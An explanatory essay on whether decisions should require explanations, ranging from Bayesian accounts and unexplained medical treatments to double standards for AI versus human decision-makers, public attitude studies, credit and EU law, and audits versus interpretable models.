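One possible reason is that people in experiments of this kind often revise their beliefs too little. If someone moves only from 50% to 55% when the correct answer is 60%, a good explanation that raises their estimate further can make it more accurate. Someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would already be at 60%, so the same increase would make them less accurate. Whether giving extra credit to explained beliefs is an error therefore depends partly on what other errors it offsets.

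### Counting an explanation once

Bayes' rule already favors hypotheses that explain the evidence well. In the coin example, the heads-heavy hypothesis rises from 50% to 60% because it makes heads less surprising, and the bonus then raises it again for the same reason. On this view, people can properly value explanations as long as they count each merit only once.

Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo developed this idea in a 2020 paper. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *What makes an explanation good enough?* (2021), they used Bayes' rule to study what people value in explanations. These values include simplicity and what they call co-explanation, the ability to solve several puzzles with one answer. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism did this for electricity and magnetism.

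Conspiracy theories also appeal to people by explaining details that seem odd. Timothy McVeigh bombed a government building in Oklahoma City, then drove away without a number plate and with a loaded gun, and the police arrested him. Some people couldn't believe that a criminal mastermind would be so careless, and found it easier to believe that he was a scapegoat.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careless bomber has a 5% chance of making each of the two mistakes, and so a 0.25% chance of making both. If conspirators had framed McVeigh, the chance of both might be 50%. The conspiracy theory then makes the facts 200 times as likely, and in that respect it is a much better explanation. But if the chance of such a conspiracy was one in a million beforehand, it is still only about one in 5,000 after the arrest. Someone who judges the theory only by how neatly it connects the facts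 ignores how unlikely the conspiracy was at the start. DeDeo calls this a "lopsided aesthetic" and thinks that talking to people with different tastes in explanation is the best protection against it.

On this account, preferring explained beliefs is reasonable in general but wrong in particular cases. The students Lombrozo tested, for example, were right to think that one disease is usually more likely than two, but some kept to that assumption when the figures contradicted it. The account is less helpful when nobody knows the starting probability, as with many scientific theories. Two people could then follow Bayes' rule and still disagree about how probable a simple theory is.

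### Treatments without a mechanism

Scientists and doctors sometimes don't just favour explained results, but refuse to accept a result until somebody knows the mechanism behind it. London thinks medicine's history is a warning against this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. Patients would have gone without both drugs if doctors had insisted on knowing the mechanism.

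London also describes treatments that had a persuasive theory behind them but didn't help patients live longer than milder treatments did. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and nearby lymph nodes. They reasoned that the more tissue they removed, the less likely the cancer was to return. Trials eventually showed that women who had less drastic treatment lived just as long. In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. The theory was that a higher dose would kill more of the cancer and the transplant would repair the damage to the marrow. Trials found that these women lived no longer than women who had ordinary doses.

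In both cases the theory failed, and it also made doctors so confident that they were slow to run the trials. Patients went through gruelling treatment in the meantime. This looks like a harmful instance of the error of judgement, since doctors gave a treatment more credit than the evidence warranted because they could explain why it should work.

London accepts requiring explanations in some fields. Engineers know the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether a design will stand, so it makes sense to demand that calculation before anyone builds it. Medical knowledge of causes is much patchier. London quotes Aristotle's advice not to demand an explanation in all matters alike, because sometimes it is enough to establish the fact.

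These cases show that both kinds of mistake happen, but not how often, because London chose them for being striking. Someone arguing the opposite could cite imatinib, which chemists designed to block the protein that drives one kind of leukaemia and which works extremely well. They could contrast it with the many folk remedies that had no known mechanism and turned out to be useless. To estimate how often each mistake happens, researchers would have to take all the treatments doctors tried in some period and count how many worked among those with a known mechanism and among those without one.

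London does give one figure closer to a rate. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. Most of these drugs have some theory behind them, so a plausible mechanism is far from enough to ensure that a drug succeeds. But companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, and the figure has no comparison group. If only one in a thousand substances chosen without a theory would win approval, a one-in-ten success rate would mean that theories were very helpful.

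### What a mechanism adds

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers typically need evidence both that the outcome varies with the supposed cause and that a mechanism connects them. Knowing the mechanism helps researchers rule out chance findings and predict whether a result will hold for new patients.

When two drugs have identical trial results, a doctor is right to be more confident in the one with a plausible mechanism, because its result is less likely to be due to chance. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments that have no plausible mechanism, and only 1% of them work. The trials detect 80% of the treatments that work and give false positives for 5% of those that don't. Then 8 good treatments and about 50 useless ones will pass, so a treatment that passes has only a 14% chance of working. If the researchers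 instead test 1,000 treatments with plausible mechanisms, and 20% of those work, 160 good treatments and 40 useless ones will pass, and the chance rises to 80%.

But the doctor could also ask for another trial. For the 58 approved treatments without a known mechanism, the chance that a treatment works rises to about 72% if it passes a second trial and about 98% if it also passes a third. So it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for an unexplained treatment, but it would be an error to reject it however many trials it passes, as a strict requirement for a mechanism would do.

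How much extra evidence to ask for depends on how good the theories are. The 20% in the example assumes that researchers can tell plausible mechanisms from implausible ones. In a field where they mostly can't, the two groups of treatments would succeed about equally often, and a plausible mechanism would be little evidence that a treatment works. For example, researchers had reasons to expect that high doses of vitamins would prevent disease. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped it early because the people taking them were developing lung cancer and dying more often than those who took neither.

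Knowledge of mechanisms is harder to replace when doctors treat people unlike those in the trials. Clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, works only after liver enzymes convert it into its active form. Some people inherit a weak version of the main enzyme, so the drug protects them less. A trial that reports only an average benefit wouldn't reveal this, but a doctor who knows the mechanism can give these patients a different drug. A hospital could in principle discover the same pattern from records alone if it had enough patients and had tested their genes, but without knowing the mechanism it would have little reason to look at the genes for this enzyme.

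One of Russo and Williamson's examples also shows the harm that waiting for an explanation can do. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women. The death rate among the mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors remained unconvinced until germ theory supplied a mechanism decades later. They had some reason to doubt Semmelweis's explanation that particles from corpses caused the deaths. But handwashing was cheap and almost harmless, so they could have adopted it because of the figures while they debated the cause. Radical mastectomy was expensive and harmful, so it needed a trial even though a good theory supported it.

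## Whether machines are held to a stricter standard than people

Hospitals rely on doctors who can't fully explain their own judgements. If a hospital rejects an accurate program because nobody can explain its predictions, it may be applying an unequal standard. That would be a bias unless some relevant difference between doctors and programs justified it.

London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". The charge applies when someone prefers a less accurate model "without concrete assurance" that its risks to patients "are offset by the expectation of additional benefits to patients". Suppose a screening service reads a million scans a year, and 1% of them show cancer. If a black box would detect 90% of the cancers and a readable model 89%, the readable model would miss 100 more. The service would need evidence that readability prevents at least as much harm,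 for example by helping radiologists catch the model's mistakes. If the two models were equally accurate, there would be no extra risk to offset and the charge wouldn't apply.

London adds that many medical decisions are as hard to inspect as a neural network. When doctors decide whether a trial's results apply to an older patient with several illnesses, they often rely on associations that their colleagues can't examine. A hospital can at least test a program on thousands of past cases, count its errors and improve it.

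### The case for equal standards

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that people demand too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. One of its targets is a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which opposed using any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators in fields such as medicine, law and finance to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if these were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human experts in those fields can't meet the committee's standard of explanation either.

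When people explain a decision, they usually give reasons and leave out the mental process. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, her friends don't ask what happened in her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour through beliefs and aims the intentional stance. Official decisions work similarly. A judge can say which facts counted most in choosing a sentence, but not how their brain weighed them. Appeals don't provide that explanation either, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witness to believe.

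Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the same kind of explanation for machines' decisions. For instance, a car insurer could tell a customer that driving at night raised the price, and that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate by doing no more than 10% of their driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations like these. They object to demanding access to a system's inner workings, especially when that would force an organisation to use a worse system.

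The argument is about equality, so it doesn't determine how strict the common standard should be. Because people often give false reasons for their choices, someone could conclude that banks should check loan officers more carefully rather than check machines less. Zerilli and colleagues answer that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

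### Access to the design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for machines, partly because engineers can meet it. Engineers can often describe how a program is built, whereas nobody can trace how a loan officer's brain produced a refusal. If transparency is worth having whenever it is easy to provide, people should ask for more of it where more is available. Engineers can also redesign a program, which gives them more responsibility for its decisions than anyone has for the decisions of another adult.

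Their main example is the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 Max in Indonesia, which killed 189 people. A sensor gave a false reading of the plane's angle, and a flight-control program that relied on this one sensor pushed the nose down. Knowing that the design depended on a single sensor would help people prevent another crash, whereas the explanation that the program "believed" the nose was too high, though true in a sense, would not.

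This is a good reason to make manufacturers open their designs to safety inspectors. It is a weaker reason to require interpretable models, because engineers wrote this program's rules themselves and the flaw still reached passengers. Günther and Kasirzadeh also treat the stricter standard only as a default, which could be set aside if it kept out an opaque system that might lead to a breakthrough.

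Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that some networks' answers can't be explained by reasons like Mary's. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value multiplied by the cube root of another's. It may be true that the network would have labelled a picture a dog if one pixel had been blue, but people can't understand that as a reason or use it to predict the answer for the next picture. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must fall back on explanations of the network's design, which seems only partly right. An engineer can describe the network's layers and training without being able to say why it labelled a picture a dog, so for some purposes the choice may be between judging the network by its results and not using it.

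### Unfamiliar mistakes

The philosopher Scott Hill accepts in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people may be as opaque as machines, but argues that human opacity is familiar. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so people know roughly what to expect from each other. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. A prejudiced loan officer will probably be prejudiced in ways that regulators have seen before, but a program might discriminate in a new way that is harder to detect. Hill sees no double standard here, because the stricter standard would also apply to any new kinds of human whose minds varied as much as AI systems do.

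This is probably the best of the replies, but its strength depends on the machine. A credit model that can only output a probability of default can do fewer unexpected things than an AI agent that can write programs and send messages. Hill's argument supports testing systems in unusual situations as well as explaining them. Testing alone may not be enough, though, because testers have to think of a situation before they can test it. The pneumonia researchers, for example, had not thought of asthma until they read the rule.

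### Scale and accountability

One argument for holding machines to a stricter standard is that a program may decide millions of cases, while a loan officer decides a few hundred. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions, such as those of supreme court judges, also affect millions, and that a wider effect only raises the stakes.

That reply leaves out one effect of scale. Copies of a program make the same mistakes. Suppose a reliable borrower applies to five banks, and each bank's officers have an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing the application. The chance that all five refuse is one in 100,000. If the banks all use the same model, and it has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing this borrower, the chance is one in ten. A regulator could reasonably demand more of a model that most lenders share than of one officer or a model that only one lender uses.

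Another argument for a stricter standard is that a company can dismiss a careless employee, and a court can fine or imprison a dishonest one, but neither can punish a program. Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment exists because people have motives that lead them to act badly, and that programs don't need deterring. Although this is true of programs, the companies that own them do need deterring. A lender may profit from a model that underestimates risk, and its choice of that model could be harder to detect if the model is opaque. Regulators can hold the lender responsible, provided they can find out what the model does.

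### Planning one's life

Explanations also matter to people who want to know what they could do differently. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque decisions undermine autonomy, meaning people's ability to shape their lives through their own plans. Suppose a company rejects a job applicant because of weak references. If the applicant isn't told the reason, they may spend a year on another qualification when they needed better references, and be rejected again. This can happen even if the company's system is accurate and fair.

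The argument applies equally to people and machines, since a hiring committee that doesn't explain its decisions does the same damage as a program that doesn't. Vaassen thinks applicants need to know which changes would alter the result, however the system encodes them, so the model need not be simple. They also need to know this before they apply, while they can still act on it, so a letter sent after each refusal may come too late. The argument is weaker where people can't change the relevant facts. For example, a patient with a suspected stroke can do little with an explanation of which features of a scan mattered.

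### What people say they want

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. In one, 170 Americans rated how important an explanation was in 20 uses of AI, even if the system was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. In representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, the average rating across all the uses was 3.7. But when people had to give up either accuracy or explanation, they put accuracy first, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. These were also the situations in which they had rated explanations as most important.

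People who have time to discuss the choice don't always put accuracy first. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members of the public, who heard from experts and debated for five days. They then voted on which of three systems an organisation should use in each of four situations. The table gives the votes of all 36 jurors.

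| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors mostly wanted the best result. One group compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other cases, jurors gave more weight to helping people learn from a decision and to finding biases in the system. The two juries disagreed about recruitment: 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three. The organisers had set the accuracy levels to create a clear choice, so the votes show what people would prefer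 if there were a trade-off, not whether there is one.

These studies didn't test whether people demand as much from human experts, but a team of psychologists did. In three experiments, they found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The team thinks people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. It concludes that holding "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" to a higher standard than people could harm society. The British Psychological Society points out in its account of the research that "yet more accurate" is an important qualification, because someone first has to show that an algorithm is more accurate at the job in question.

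### What people do with explanations

People who say they value explanations may not look at them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private American lender that was issuing real loans of $10,000. The experiment had 2,512 participants recruited online, according to Recruiting News Network. Participants had to choose between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI system and the other high risk, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. About 80% chose to see the ratings, but when they could also see an explanation of the ratings, only about 45% did.

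Some participants earned a bonus if the borrower repaid. They were more likely than others to look at the rating, but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might mention race or gender. In one version of the experiment, the difference in avoidance was about 10 percentage points, but it almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender. These participants seem to have wanted the profitable prediction without knowing that it might be discriminatory. People who did learn that the system had penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to overrule it.

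In a second experiment, people considered a borrower whom the AI system had rated as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the rating depended on the gap, they now had grounds to distrust it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers took them through this reasoning, in which case it went up by 23.7%.

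The participants weren't professional loan officers, who might have to justify ignoring an explanation. Still, the results suggest that a bank can't rely on its staff to consult explanations voluntarily, especially when an explanation might stop a profitable loan. Requiring the bank to send its reasons to applicants avoids part of this problem, because applicants want to know why the bank made its decision.

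### What the law requires

American credit law sets broadly the same standard for people and machines. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons given for a refusal must relate to the factors the system scored if the decision was automated, or to the facts the officer reviewed if a person made it. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the lender must name the real factor, even if its connection with repayment may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car.

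Lenders can choose how to identify the main reasons for a refusal. They may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Two lawful notices about the same refusal could therefore give different reasons.

The rule can restrict the model only indirectly. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. How much this restricts lenders depends on how accurately an explanation produced after a decision can describe how the algorithm reached it.

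European data protection law treats machines differently from people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Article 22 gives no such rights to someone refused a loan by an officer who didn't use software.

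Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation. The clearest statement of one is in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which van der Veer and colleagues note is not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scores:

- In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.
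- In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it considered a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result.

In the Austrian case, the court said that sending the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but that describing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Zerilli and colleagues recommend something similar, and a credit agency can provide such a description without giving up a complex model.

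The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also regulates how developers design systems. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act doesn't ban black boxes or say how much accuracy a developer should give up for transparency, so whether Article 13 restricts the choice of model may depend on how strictly it is interpreted. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

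Under Article 86 of the Act, people who suffer significant harm from a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not cover decisions that people make without an AI system.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, think lawmakers are wrong to rely on explanations produced after the fact. They call the usual methods "insincere-by-design" because they often fail to identify the actual reasons for a decision and so can't show whether anyone deserves blame for it. They would prefer lawmakers to decide openly whether a particular use needs an interpretable model, and to accept that it may be less accurate. Their criticism applies well to a bank that explains refusals with a stand-in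 model, but less well to the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested, because an agency can find out exactly how changing a fact would alter its model's result.

### Restricting models or auditing them

A regulator that wants more than reasons for individual decisions has three broad options. It can allow only simple models, allow any model and audit it, or require developers to prove that their models perform well.

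*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares the first two options using a principal-agent model, which economists use to study cases where one party relies on another with different aims. Here a regulator relies on a lender to build a credit model. The full model is too complex for the regulator to examine, so the regulator sees only a summary based on a few facts about the applicants. The regulator can either require the lender to use a simple model based on those facts alone or allow any model whose summary matches the one the regulator wants.

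Suppose applicants fall into four groups of equal size. The lender wants risk estimates for ordinary times, while the regulator wants estimates for a recession, when people who use a lot of their credit are more likely to default. The summary covers one fact, either late payments or credit use.

| Applicants | Regulator's preferred estimate | Lender's preferred estimate | Simple model using late payments | Any model, audited on late payments | Any model, audited on credit use |
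|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, low credit use | 10% | 8% | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| No late payments, high credit use | 30% | 24% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Late payments, low credit use | 30% | 28% | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| Late payments, high credit use | 50% | 44% | 40% | 48% | 50% |

The simple model gives the right average for people with and without late payments, but it ignores credit use, so every estimate is 10 points away from what the regulator wants. Auditing the lender's model on late payments raises all its estimates by 4 points, which also makes those two averages correct. The audited model still distinguishes between low and high credit use, though not quite as the regulator would like, and each estimate is only 2 points off.

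In general, the simple model loses whatever part of the regulator's preferred estimates the summary can't capture. The audit loses whatever part of the *disagreement* the summary can't capture. Blattner and colleagues prove that auditing is better for the regulator exactly when its loss is smaller:

min average (*f* − *r* − *s*)² < min average (*r* − *s*)²

Here *f* is the lender's preferred estimate for an applicant, *r* is the regulator's, and *s* is a weighted sum of the facts in the summary. The weights are those that make each side as small as possible. In the example, the left side is 2², or 4, and the right side is 10², or 100.

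Restricting the lender to a simple model can be better for the regulator if the two disagree strongly about something the audit doesn't cover. Suppose the lender treated high credit use as a good sign, and preferred estimates of 24%, 16%, 44% and 36% for the four groups. An audit on late payments would change nothing, because the averages are already right, but every estimate would be 14 points off. The regulator would then be better off with the simple model. Blattner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a credit line secured on a home is a good sign in ordinary times and a bad sign in a recession.

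A regulator can also improve the audit by choosing the right fact to ask for. Late payments account for more of the variation in the lender's original estimates than credit use does, so a general-purpose summary would report late payments. But the disagreement is about credit use, and auditing credit use removes it completely, as the last column of the table shows. Blattner and colleagues call an explanation chosen this way a targeted explainer. Their theory therefore favours asking how a model handles the regulator's specific concern over asking for the best overall description of the model.

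One study used about 300,000 American credit records and boosted trees with more than 500 facts about each borrower. With no regulation, the lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants from the white majority than applicants from ethnic and racial minorities. Making the lender use a simple regression on a few facts reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse. An audit based on a general summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted audit brought it close to zero, while the predictions remained good.

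### What the comparison assumes

The mathematical result assumes that the regulator and the lender both judge estimates by squared error, and that the summary is an accurate weighted sum. It also assumes that the regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does, and knows how its own aims differ from the lender's. Finally, it assumes enough data for estimation error not to matter, which removes one of the main advantages of simple models. A regulator can't target an audit in this way if it suspects that something is wrong with a model but doesn't know what.

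The comparison also treats transparency only as a way to control the lender. It leaves out the benefit of staff finding mistakes by reading a simple model, and an applicant's interest in knowing what to change. A regression on a few facts also poorly represents what simple models can do. A good additive model using many more facts would probably have predicted better, although a regulator with little time might not be able to check all of it.

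### Proof of performance

London would require proof that medical systems perform well. Developers would run trials against standard care and test each system on data from several places, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy as conditions changed. Zerilli and colleagues suggest matching the amount of checking to the stakes. They want regular reviews of how well the system or person performs in parole decisions or medical screening, but think a certificate issued before use may be enough for film recommendations.

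Results are a less reliable guide when they depend on luck or on changing conditions. Blattner and colleagues argue in an early version of their paper that regulators generally shouldn't rely on outcomes alone. Suppose a lender predicts that 5% of its borrowers will default, and 8% do. The lender may have chosen a model that understated the risk, or an unforeseen recession may have begun. If the regulator fines the lender either way, even an honest lender has a reason to refuse risky borrowers who would probably repay. A lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

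A regulator can combine these policies, for example by auditing models before lenders use them and fining lenders later if the results are bad. Refused applicants would not learn the reasons from either measure, so a separate rule would still have to require lenders to give them.
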